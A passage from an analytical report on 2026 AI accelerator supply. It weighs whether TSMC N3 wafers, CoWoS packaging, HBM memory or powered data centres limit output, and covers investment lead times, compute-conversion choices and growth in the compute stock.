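Queues tend to overstate demand. Customers who fear a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need, and two of them may be planning to serve the same users. Wei said he believed what each customer told him, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". On the same call, an analyst suggested that demand for TSMC's 3 nm and newer chips was 30–50% above supply. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". A forecaster shouldn't treat such a gap as the number of extra chips customers would buy.

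Inventories are probably the best evidence, if analysts know where they are, because parts pile up in front of a bottleneck. If logic dies and HBM are both waiting for packaging, packaging is the limit. If packaging lines are idle while logic dies pile up, memory is the likely limit. If finished accelerators are piling up, the limit is further down the chain, such as in data centres. TSMC told investors that it checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. But companies also stockpile whatever they expect to run short of, so Nvidia's inventory of HBM could mean either that memory was plentiful or that Nvidia was worried about its supply. Company accounts rarely give enough detail to tell which.

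The input that limits output may also be something other than packaging, memory or fab capacity. Wei said that testers, the machines that check finished chips, were in short supply because some products now need more testing. He added that TSMC moves money to whichever tools are the bottleneck, sometimes in wafer production and sometimes in packaging.

### Packaging or N3 wafers in 2026?

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues argued that wafer production had become the dominant bottleneck and that packaging was tight but easing. They wrote that TSMC planned packaging around the supply of N3 wafers because it had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it couldn't make. Customers could also go elsewhere for packaging, as Nvidia did when it used Amkor for H200s bound for China.

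TSMC had seemed to agree in January. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* summarises management as calling TSMC's own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI. But management was answering a question about electricity, so the answer is weak evidence of whether wafers were scarcer than packaging.

By July the emphasis had changed. On the call that Wang summed up as "extremely tight", Wei said packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", and later called the packaging gap "bigger" without saying than what. Earlier that month, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) had reported that shortages of both advanced wafers and packaging were sending customers to other chipmakers and packaging companies. Chen reported that both shortages lasted into September.

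Some of the disagreement is about the word "tight", which means that customers want more than TSMC can supply. Several inputs can be tight at once, and an input can stay tight while its shortage shrinks. Conditions may also have changed after March. TSMC raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion at the start of the year to $60–64 billion in July, mainly because demand kept growing, although Wei said that more expensive tools were also a reason.

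The next table uses the earlier supply estimates to show roughly how many accelerators each input would allow in 2026 if every accelerator were of one kind. It assumes that TSMC processes 1.2 million packaging wafers, that memory makers supply 4.4 billion gigabytes of HBM, that N3 capacity is 170,000 wafers a month with 60% going to AI, and that a Rubin has the same package size and memory as a B300. The logic figure for Blackwell is an upper limit because it assumes that all N5-family wafers go to AI.

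| If all accelerators were | Packaging allows | Memory allows | Logic allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (N3) | 19 million | 15 million | 8 million |
| B300 (N5 family) | 19 million | 15 million | up to 44 million |
| B200 (N5 family) | 19 million | 22 million | up to 44 million |

Chiam and colleagues are clearly right about Rubin, because N3 capacity would run out at about half the number of units that memory and packaging allow. Logic capacity is far from limiting Blackwell output.

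Nvidia makes both Rubins and Blackwells. If AI's N3 wafers all went into 8 million Rubins, the remaining packaging would be enough for 10.6 million Blackwells, and the remaining memory would be enough for 10.2 million if they were B200s or 6.8 million if they were B300s. For B200s, the difference between the packaging and memory limits is well within the error of these estimates. If networking chips and other products took a tenth of the packaging wafers, packaging would run out before memory for B200s, at 8.8 million.

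Both sides can be right, because one input can limit Rubins while another limits Blackwells. More N3 wafers would let Nvidia build more Rubins, but packaging capacity is fully used, so each one would replace a Blackwell. Total computing power would rise, but the number of accelerators would stay the same. More packaging capacity would let Nvidia build more Blackwells, as long as there was enough memory for them. This is only a sketch, because Google's and Amazon's chips also use these inputs, in different proportions.

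TSMC's Wei welcomed Intel's EMIB packaging because it would help TSMC sell more wafers. It couldn't do that if TSMC had already sold every wafer it could make, but it could for nodes with wafers to spare, or in later years as new fabs open. Wei was answering a question about a competitor, though, and had an obvious reason to sound unconcerned.

Customers' behaviour is more convincing evidence that packaging is a constraint. TrendForce (2026) relays reports that Nvidia, Google and Amazon may all use EMIB for future accelerators. Adapting a design to another company's packaging takes work, and customers would have less reason to do it if CoWoS were plentiful. Lower cost or larger packages could also attract them, so this evidence isn't conclusive either.

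TSMC is expanding its capacity for both advanced chips and packaging. In October 2026 it had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, according to 张, and its plans for Taiwan include 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging. A forecast for 2026 should treat N3 capacity as the limit on N3 accelerators, and packaging and memory as joint limits on total output, because naming one bottleneck for the whole industry would omit this difference.

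### Why uncertainty lowers expected output

Forecasters often make a best estimate for each input and take the smallest. If the estimates are uncertain, the result is usually too high.

Suppose the best estimate is that each of the three inputs will be enough for 1.0 million accelerators, and each is equally likely to turn out higher or lower. A surplus of one input can't make up for a shortage of another, so output reaches 1.0 million only if none falls short. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight.

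The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the estimates are. If each input follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with the same median, then typical output, measured by the geometric mean, is:

typical output = median × e^(−0.846σ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 0.846 is how far below the mean the lowest of three draws from a standard normal distribution falls on average. With σ = 0.2, each input has about a two-thirds chance of being between 18% below and 22% above its median, and typical output is about 16% below the common median. With σ = 0.1 the shortfall is 8%, and with σ = 0.3 it is 22%. Adding a fourth input, such as testers, with the same median and σ = 0.2 would increase the shortfall from 16% to 19%.

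The effect is smaller when one input is clearly the scarcest. In the example with limits of 1.2, 1.0 and 1.5 million, the same uncertainty puts typical output about 5% below 1.0 million. Memory is the limit 71% of the time, packaging 25% and logic 4%. Because packaging is sometimes the limit, 20% more of it raises typical output by about 3%, whereas it added nothing when the numbers were exact.

The three estimates share some errors. For example, all three depend on the same packaging yield, so if it is lower than expected, all three limits fall. Shared errors make the total more uncertain but reduce the bias from taking a minimum. If the logarithms of the three limits have a correlation of 0.5, the 16% shortfall becomes 11%, and with a correlation of 1 it disappears.

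A simulation can handle uncertainty in these inputs without a formula. The forecaster draws a random value for each input, including any shared errors, takes the smallest of the resulting limits on output, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give a range for output and the probability that each input is the limiting one.

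## How fast supply grows when an input is scarce

The limits on packaging, memory and logic are temporary, because a shortage gives suppliers a reason to produce more and customers a reason to look for alternatives. These responses can take months or years, so a firm limit on next quarter's supply may be little help in forecasting supply in 2030.

### Lead times

The table lists the main responses, roughly from fastest to slowest.

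| Response | Time before it adds output |
|---|---|
| Running existing lines harder | Within the same year |
| Diverting capacity from other products | Within the same year |
| Outsourcing | Months if the other company has spare packaging lines; years for logic dies |
| Adding tools to an existing building | 6–9 months for packaging tools to arrive; about 18 months or more for a logic fab |
| Building a new fab | 3–5 years |

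Chipmakers can quickly get more output from existing lines, but the gains are usually small. C.C. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC had used AI to raise productivity in its fabs by 1–2%. On N3 lines that make 170,000 wafers a month, a gain of that size would add 1,700–3,400 wafers a month. TSMC can also move some work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines, but this helps only if one of them has spare capacity.

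Outsourcing is fast when another company already has suitable machines, but a company that has to buy new ones waits as long as TSMC does. Focus Taiwan reported in April that TSMC would keep working with outside packaging companies while it expanded its own lines. Those companies may also be running out of spare capacity. In July, *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026) reported that packaging companies and makers of older kinds of chips were raising prices as the shortage spread.

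Moving logic dies to another manufacturer is much slower because the chip must be redesigned. This takes three to five years by Wei's figures for a new design, including the time to increase production. Preparing for two manufacturers from the start avoids some of the delay. Tesla is doing this with Samsung and TSMC for its AI5 and AI6 chips, according to Chiam and colleagues.

For packaging tools, Chen gave a lead time of at least seven to nine months in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave up to eight months in October, and HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026), a short Hungarian news item, gave six to eight. These figures may all come from the same few industry contacts. They also cover only delivery, and TSMC still has to install the machines and get the line working well, so about a year from order to useful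 output is a reasonable guess. A tool ordered in August 2026 with a nine-month lead time would arrive in May 2027 and add to output for at most half of that year.

Capacity may also grow more slowly than the number of tools. HardverFokusz.hu notes that machines process fewer units per hour when packages are larger and have more memory, and that these packages take longer to test.

Equipping a logic fab takes longer. TSMC said in January 2026 that the building for its second Arizona fab was complete and that it would install tools during the year. Volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, at least 18 months after the building was finished. TSMC can sometimes get space without building anything. It is closing two old fabs that process 150 mm and 200 mm wafers and plans to use the space for leading-edge products.

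Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a completely new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up production. He was answering a question about Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty. But independent data broadly supports his estimate. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a paper on an economic model of AI, cites a study by VerWey of 635 fabs from 1990 to 2020, which found an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to first production, depending on the region. That doesn't include the time to reach full output, and many of those fabs were simpler than today's.

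A forecaster should count these years from the start of construction, because TSMC often announces a fab long after construction starts. In October 2026 it announced a second new N3 fab in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months later. Presumably construction had already begun, or TSMC had planned the building for another node.

### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

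Chip suppliers can give AI a larger share of existing output without building anything. Chiam and colleagues estimate that smartphones will use 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, about a fifth of TSMC's N3 output at 170,000 wafers a month. They calculate how many more accelerators TSMC could make if it moved some of those wafers to AI:

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubins | Rubins per wafer | Or extra TPU v7s | TPU v7s per wafer |
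|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 4.6 | 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 6.4 | 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two Rubin figures are consistent, since 21,850 wafers at 6.4 Rubins each would make 140,000, which rounds to 0.1 million. Both imply far fewer than the 17 per wafer calculated earlier. Chiam and colleagues don't say whether their estimate includes the other N3 chips in a Rubin system. To explain the whole gap, those chips would need about 1.7 times as much wafer capacity as the compute dies, assuming the same yield. That seems like a lot, so the difference remains unexplained.

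Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few percent, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs of a fall of just over 10%. If phone makers cut their N3 orders by 15%, the freed wafers would be enough for about 0.4 million Rubins. Even the 25% scenario would increase AI's N3 wafers by only about 9%, assuming AI already has 60% of the total.

The actual cut could be smaller than the fall in phone sales. Expensive memory hurts sales of cheap phones most, and Wei told investors in April that high-end phones, which use TSMC's advanced chips, were still selling well. He also said that TSMC didn't favour some customers over others, but the company has an interest in reassuring its phone customers, and Chiam and colleagues write that AI customers were getting clear priority.

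Lower sales of phones and PCs also free memory. Chiam and colleagues compare the freed memory with HBM demand bit for bit, which makes it look more useful for accelerators than it is. If HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity per bit, the wafers behind the freed memory can make only a third as much HBM:

| Fall in consumer device sales | Ordinary DRAM freed | HBM from the same wafers | Share of 2026 HBM demand |
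|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 billion gigabits | 3.7 billion gigabits | 11% |
| 25% | 27.7 billion gigabits | 9.2 billion gigabits | 26% |
| 50% | 55.4 billion gigabits | 18.5 billion gigabits | 53% |

The 25% case therefore covers about a quarter of HBM demand instead of almost 80%. Memory makers would also need enough equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies.

Chiam and colleagues expect consumer sales to fall 10–15% and think memory makers have already planned for it. A forecaster who adds the memory freed by this fall to the makers' planned HBM output could therefore count it twice. Ordinary servers also need more memory, and profit margins on ordinary DRAM are now similar to those on HBM, so memory makers have little reason to switch to HBM unless customers pay more for it.

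### Why suppliers hold back

TSMC was slow to raise its investment after the AI boom began in late 2022. Figures TSMC gave in January 2026 imply that it spent an average of $33 billion a year on buildings and equipment in 2021 and 2022. It then spent about $30 billion in 2023, $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. Since a fab takes years to reach full output, the lower spending in 2023 and 2024 probably contributed to the N3 shortage of 2026.

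The chip industry has often built too much during booms and been left with idle factories when demand fell. A fab's owner still bears most of its cost when orders disappear. Wei told investors in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. He said he had spent months asking cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and had checked their finances.

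Suppose a unit of capacity earns a profit *G* if customers use it and makes a loss *L* if they don't. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance that they will use it is higher than:

*L* ÷ (*L* + *G*)

If TSMC could gain or lose the same amount by building new capacity, building makes sense for it only when the chance of a profit is above 50%. An AI developer might earn far more from the resulting chips than TSMC would, so it would want TSMC to build even when that chance was lower. A sensible decision by TSMC can therefore leave its customers short of chips.

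Prepayments reduce this problem by moving some of the risk to the customer. In the same example, a payment that covers half of TSMC's possible loss lowers the required chance from 50% to 33%. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that some TSMC customers may have to pay in advance.

Chiam and colleagues write that both TSMC and the memory makers lack cleanroom space, the dust-free areas that chipmaking tools need. Even a customer that pays in advance today has to wait for new cleanrooms to be built. Because packaging lines are useless without wafers, a shortage of N3 wafers can also slow investment in packaging, even while packaging is scarce. A forecast of several years of growth in packaging capacity will probably be too high if it doesn't account for wafer supply.

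TSMC has raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. The midpoint of the new range is 52% more than TSMC spent in 2025 and about twice what it spent in 2024. Under the original budget, TSMC planned to spend 70–80% on advanced chip production and 10–20%, or about $5–11 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

Wei said that spending in 2026 would add little to output that year and only marginally more in 2027, according to TrendForce. In October, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth to 44% but left its capital spending budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). 张 reports that the average analyst forecast for TSMC's 2027 spending is $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs forecasting $85 billion and UBS $90 billion.

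TSMC also limits how fast it raises spending. In April it told investors that it expected revenue to grow faster than spending over the next several years, though its 2026 budget is growing slightly faster than revenue. A forecast in which TSMC's spending grows much faster than its revenue for several years would therefore need an explanation, such as large prepayments from customers.

Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though the company hasn't confirmed it. TechSpot reports that wafer prices may also rise by up to 20% in 2027. Higher packaging prices won't reduce demand for accelerators much. Packaging for a Blackwell costs about $1,060, so a 20% rise would add roughly $210, less than 1% of the $30,000 price that *GATE* gives for the older and cheaper H100. Higher prices will mainly make the next round of investment more profitable. They won't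 increase supply quickly, because new tools and buildings take time.

### Adjustment costs in the GATE model

A model of the whole economy can't track every factory and order. In *GATE*, Epoch AI instead makes compute more expensive when people try to add it quickly. Let *x* be the compute added in a year as a share of the existing stock. The model's equation implies that the average cost of new compute, relative to its cost with no bottlenecks, is:

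cost multiple = ((1 + *ax*)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ*ax*)

Here *a* is a timescale, which determines how soon fast growth becomes expensive, and χ is an exponent that determines how steeply the cost then rises. Epoch AI's default values are two years for *a* and 4 for χ. They give these results:

| Compute added per year, as a share of the stock | Average cost multiple | Cost multiple for the last unit |
|---|---|---|
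| 10% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 8 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |

*GATE* also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Even with this loss, adding compute at a continuous rate of 100% a year doubles the stock in about a year, but the new compute costs ten times as much as it would without bottlenecks.

These values are mostly judgements. Epoch AI based the timescale on VerWey's construction times. It chose the exponent because chip supply seemed harder to expand than other kinds of capital, for which it assumed an exponent of 2. It considers a timescale of one to four years and an exponent of 3 to 5 plausible. Across those ranges, the multiple for adding 100% of the stock varies from 2.3 to 156.

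The paper says in its example that, with a one-year timescale and quadratic costs, investing at a rate of 100% of the stock would lose about 70% of the investment to adjustment costs. Its equation gives a loss of about 27%, so the 70% figure seems to be the share kept rather than the share lost.

The default values look much too pessimistic for recent growth. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, the equation gives a cost multiple of about 18. Assuming an H100 costs $30,000 without bottlenecks, each H100-equivalent would have cost more than $500,000, far above what anyone paid.

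One reason is that *GATE* takes its starting price from the market price of an H100 during a boom, so that price may already include some of the cost of rapid growth. Another is that the model tracks the stock of compute but doesn't separately track factory capacity. Once the industry has built enough factories to double the compute stock each year, continuing at that rate shouldn't cost ten times the normal price every year. But the equation applies the same penalty no matter how long the growth has lasted. It is therefore a better guide to the cost of an unexpected surge than of growth that suppliers have prepared for.

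A simpler alternative is a fixed cap that no amount of spending can raise, like the yearly limits on chip production in Dean's forecast. In *GATE*, more spending always increases output, but not by much when growth is already fast. If buyers spend enough to add 100% of the existing stock in a year, doubling their spending raises this only to 128%.

In the short run, then, the two methods can give similar answers. Neither explicitly models the wait for new capacity. A buyer in *GATE* who pays enough gets the compute immediately, though in reality the packaging tools alone would take more than half a year to arrive. A fixed cap has the opposite problem over longer periods, because it holds growth to the same limit even if high prices have been funding new factories for years.

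### A rule for forecasts, tested on packaging

A practical forecast can treat supply differently depending on how far ahead it looks:

- **Up to a year ahead:** capacity is nearly fixed, so use what suppliers have already scheduled.
- **Two or three years ahead:** capacity is partly responsive, so allow for extra tools in existing buildings, diversion and outsourcing.
- **Further ahead:** estimate how much suppliers will invest, divide by the cost of a unit of capacity, and allow three to five years for new fabs.

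"Nearly fixed" means close to the schedule, which can include a lot of growth. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 2.6-fold during 2024, so a forecaster who assumed it would stay flat would have been badly wrong.

Packaging forecasts since 2023 partly support the rule. Nenni's advance estimate for the end of 2025 matched the later one, but estimates for 2026 have risen by almost 50% since mid-2025. Some of that increase may come from comparing different sources, but if most of it is real, packaging supply can grow substantially within 18 months, sooner than the rule suggests. This makes sense when tools arrive in under nine months and the buildings already exist. For packaging, it is probably better to treat supply as nearly fixed for only the next nine to twelve months.

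Logic fits the rule better. In January 2026 TSMC expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year, and by October it expected 44%, which would make revenue 11% higher than it forecast in January. Higher prices explain part of this. The reported 15% rise for N3 in the second half adds perhaps two percentage points. Wei has also said that TSMC's forecasts tend to be conservative, so the company may have planned for more growth than it forecast. Even with very strong demand, TSMC probably increased its output by less than 10% over what it had planned at the start of the year.

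The current boom is too recent to test the long-term part of the rule. TSMC's spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, so new fabs paid for by the increase will have most of their effect from 2028 onward.

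## From finished chips to usable computing power

A finished accelerator adds nothing to usable computing power until someone buys, installs and switches it on. A forecaster therefore has to convert the accelerators made that year into H100-equivalents (H100e), subtract those that are unsold or have no building to house them yet, and add the rest to the existing stock.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

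Epoch AI's H100e figures compare chips by their 8-bit speeds, or by their 16-bit speeds if they have no 8-bit mode (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). The next table compares the H100 with one Blackwell chip, the B200 in Nvidia's GB200 racks, at three precisions, using dense speeds from Nvidia's specifications. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the last row uses its 8-bit speed.

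| Precision | B200 (teraFLOP/s) | H100 (teraFLOP/s) | B200 in H100e | B200 in H100e, weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 990 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 1,979 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | 10,000 | 1,979 | 5.1 | 2.5 |

The same chip counts for twice as much at 4 bits as at 8. The difference is even larger for the B300, which goes from 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e) to 7.6 because its 4-bit speed is about 50% higher than the B200's. A forecaster who switched from 8-bit to 4-bit speeds when Blackwell arrived would see a jump in computing power that came only from the change of format. Many calculations need more than 4 bits of precision, so 8 bits is the safer choice for a world total.

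The last column multiplies speed by the number of bits, as Dean's total processing performance does. This removes the jump for the B200 but not for the B300, which still rises to 3.8 H100e at 4 bits. Epoch AI uses a similar weighting to compare chips' performance per dollar.

Missing specifications can matter as much as the choice of format. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, estimate Huawei's 2025 volume at 530,000 H100e, including 460,000 from the Ascend 910C chip. They found no published 8-bit speed for the 910C and assumed it runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. If it runs no faster at 8 bits, Huawei's total drops to 300,000. This would hardly change the world total but would greatly reduce an estimate of China's own production.

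### From the packaging line to a running data centre

After packaging and testing, an accelerator goes through several more stages:

1. A server maker mounts it on a board and builds the boards into racks. A GB200 rack holds 72 GPUs.
2. The chip company delivers the hardware and records the sale. Its customer may be the server maker rather than the company that will run the chip.
3. The owner puts the rack in a building with enough electricity and cooling, connects it to the other racks and tests it.
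4. The owner switches it on and uses it or rents it out, usually for several years.
5. The owner retires it when it fails, or when a newer chip would make better use of the space and power.

Chips therefore appear in sales figures before they add usable compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters between sale and use, and warns that detailed evidence is scarce. The best public example is CoreWeave, a cloud company that reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year reported that it took place "within weeks". Technical problems can make the lag much longer. In early 2025, many cloud companies reportedly received GB200 servers but couldn't use them for months because the racks overheated.

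If the total sold grows by a factor of *g* each year and every chip takes *L* years to install, then:

running share = *g*^(−*L*)

If the total number of chips sold triples each year and each chip starts running half a quarter after it is sold, 87% of the chips sold so far are running. The share falls to 76% with a lag of one quarter and 58% with two. So a large part of a fast-growing fleet is not yet in use even when nothing has gone wrong. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives similar figures for the end of 2025, when companies had sold about 20 million H100e. About 16 million were running if the lag was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two.

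Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips and 74% of Meta's were running. It derived both figures from the assumed lag and each company's fleet growth, so they aren't independent evidence that a quarter or more of the chips were idle.

A constant lag only delays growth in running compute, but a lengthening lag also slows it. If the lag went from one quarter to two during a year in which the total compute sold tripled, running compute would grow only 2.3-fold.

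Using one typical lag for every chip can also give the wrong total. Epoch AI gives the extreme example of a market where two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start work at once. For the end of 2025, a uniform one-year lag would count only the chips sold by the end of 2024, about 7 million H100e. The total in use would be about 11 million, because a third of the chips sold in 2025 would also be running.

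Counting data centres avoids the problem of lags, but the count is still incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Extrapolating from a few large sites is risky. You et al. estimated that Amazon had 2–3 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, assuming that two large campuses held about half of them. Amazon later disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million by early 2026, so the two campuses must have held a much larger share. It is also unclear whether estimates made this way cover chips sold or chips running. If they cover chips running, subtracting an installation lag counts the delay twice.

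### Chips without a buyer

Some finished accelerators reach these later stages late or not at all. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia probably meant to sell them to Chinese customers once the US government allowed it. The export rules of April 2025 had already held up 600,000–700,000 H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed for China.

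The two stockpiles had similar numbers of chips but very different amounts of computing power. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so 700,000 of them equal 700,000 H100e, or about 5% of the compute the industry sold in 2025. An H20 provides only 0.15 H100e, so all the stranded H20s come to about 100,000 H100e.

A forecast that starts from wafers and packages has to subtract these chips. The 20 million H100e figure is an estimate of chips sold, so it already excludes them.

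Stranded chips may also be sold later. AMD wrote down $800 million of MI308X chips for the Chinese market in 2025, then reversed $360 million of that later in the year when it received export licences and sold some of the chips. It is usually better to treat such chips as delayed than as lost.

### Chips waiting for powered buildings

The best first-hand evidence that chips are waiting for electricity comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on a podcast in late 2025. According to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, he said that Microsoft had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". In the longer quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella*, he said only that a company "may" end up with such chips if it can't build fast enough near power. But he then called this "my problem today" and said he lacked "warm shells", meaning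 buildings with power and water ready for servers. He confirmed the shortage of buildings but didn't say how many chips were waiting.

The reports about Amazon give a number, but they are second-hand. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) repeats an allegation that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks every month, some for sites without electricity. Sunil (2026), in *Amazon's $5 billion Nvidia AI servers sit idle in warehouses*, values the idle servers at $5 billion.

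That is small compared with the world's stock. At Epoch AI's price of $37,000 per B200, $5 billion would buy about 135,000 chips, or 340,000 H100e. The real number is lower, because the price of a server also covers processors, networking and other parts. By comparison, if the installation lag was one quarter, about 4 million H100e had been sold but were not yet running at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI also argues that a severe and lasting shortage of powered buildings would eventually reduce chip sales, since few customers will keep buying chips they can't use. Strong sales therefore suggest that most chips sold in the recent past were installed. This reasoning works only in hindsight, because customers who fear a shortage may stockpile chips for a while.

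Electricity could still become the main limit later. Since mid-2024, the record for a single data centre has doubled every 10 months in electricity (2.3-fold a year) and every 7 months in computing power (3.3-fold a year). Computing power per watt at the largest sites has therefore risen about 1.4-fold a year.

By Epoch AI's figures, a megawatt supported roughly 1,000 H100e in Nvidia's and Google's fleets at the end of 2025. The 13 million H100e sold that year therefore needed about 13 gigawatts for servers and networking. If the compute added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold and energy efficiency 1.4-fold, the new power needed each year will grow about 1.8-fold, to 23 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 40 in 2027. These figures exclude cooling and electrical losses. The world's AI chips drew tens of gigawatts in total by July 2026, about as much as New York state.

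A forecast can treat power as one more input:

usable additions = min(H100e delivered, new power × H100e per gigawatt)

When new power, meaning power in finished buildings, is the scarce input, replacing old chips becomes attractive. A megawatt supports about 340 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing power with A100s, 690 with H100s and 1,210 with GB200s, so replacing A100s with GB200s gives 3.6 times as much computing power from the same electricity. A power shortage could therefore lead owners to replace chips that still work, which would increase the compute stock.

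So far, retirement has made little difference to the total. Epoch AI's sales estimates, which start at the beginning of 2022, add up to 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2023. Even if owners had retired all of those chips by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million would have been only 8% lower. Retirement will matter more when growth slows, because older chips will then make up more of the stock.

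### How lost additions affect the stock

The supply limits in a forecast apply to the compute flow, but developers work with the compute stock. If the stock grows by a factor of *g* in a year and nothing retires, that year's additions make up this share of the year-end stock:

(*g* − 1) ÷ *g*

If the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's additions make up 60% of the year-end stock. Losing 30% of those additions, for example because packaging plants fell behind or buildings had no power, would lower the year-end stock by 18%. The stock would still grow 2.05-fold, leaving it about two and a half months behind schedule.

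The effect of a single bad year on the stock fades quickly. If additions return to plan the next year, the gap shrinks from 18% to 7% because the stock has grown so much in the meantime. If the lost chips were only late and arrive the next year, the gap disappears. But losing 30% of additions every year would put the stock 25% below plan after two years, and the gap would eventually approach 30%.

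### How fast compute has grown

Epoch AI has published three growth figures that seem to conflict:

| Growth | Quantity | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year | Compute sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 |
| About 2.5-fold a year | Compute sold each quarter | Since the start of 2024 |
| About threefold | All compute sold so far | During 2025 |

Epoch AI presents the 3.3-fold figure as growth in total available capacity, but fitted the trend to quarterly sales, not to the accumulated total. The trend also includes the 2023 surge, which the 2.5-fold figure from October 2026 leaves out. The newer figure falls below the earlier estimate's 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1 without contradicting it, because the interval doesn't account for changes in growth between periods.

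The 3.3-fold figure may also be too high because the data for AMD, Huawei and Amazon start only in 2024. Epoch AI expects this to have very little effect, but it estimates that these companies supplied 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024. Adding them that year could have raised the measured growth rate by up to about a tenth.

The tripling refers to the total stock. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 6.9 million H100e by the end of 2024, including 5.3 million that year, and about 20 million by the end of 2025. Yearly additions grew about 2.5-fold in 2025, while the total grew 2.9-fold. The total grew faster because additions had grown so quickly before 2025 that the existing stock was still small compared with them. If additions grow 2.5-fold again in 2026 and 2027, this difference will nearly disappear, with the total growing 2.6-fold in 2026 and just over 2.5-fold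 in 2027.

For a forecast that starts today, 2.5-fold is the better starting point for additions, though it may be slightly high. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July 2026.

### More chips or faster chips

Growth in computing power can come from selling more chips or from selling faster ones. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia show how much the answer depends on what one counts:

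| Nvidia's sales | Fourth quarter of 2024 | Third quarter of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.21 million | 1.03 million | −15% |
| Large logic dies | 1.41 million | 1.92 million | +36% |
| H100e | 1.24 million | 2.37 million | +92% |

Nvidia sold fewer chips but almost twice as much computing power, because it had largely moved from the H100's generation to Blackwell. But each Blackwell chip has two large dies, so Nvidia used 36% more dies, and computing power per die rose only about 40%. Part of that gain came from selling fewer H20s, which are much slower than the H100 but have a die just as large.

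The whole industry shows the same pattern. Between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, unit sales rose about 20% while computing power rose 2.9-fold. That year was unusual because the most popular chip moved to a new generation. Growth can quickly go back to coming mainly from more chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled. Computing power per chip rose only about 20%, so most of the growth came from additional chips.

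Forecasters should therefore not extrapolate from the 2025 gain in speed per chip. The next jump depends on a new generation of chips, and Rubin needs N3 wafers, which are scarce.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Other companies use many of these chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little hardware and rent most of what they use.

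The next table gives usage estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column is each central estimate divided by the 12–16 million H100e that were probably running.

| Developer | H100e in use, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11–15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10–13% |
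| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7–10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6–8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4–5% |

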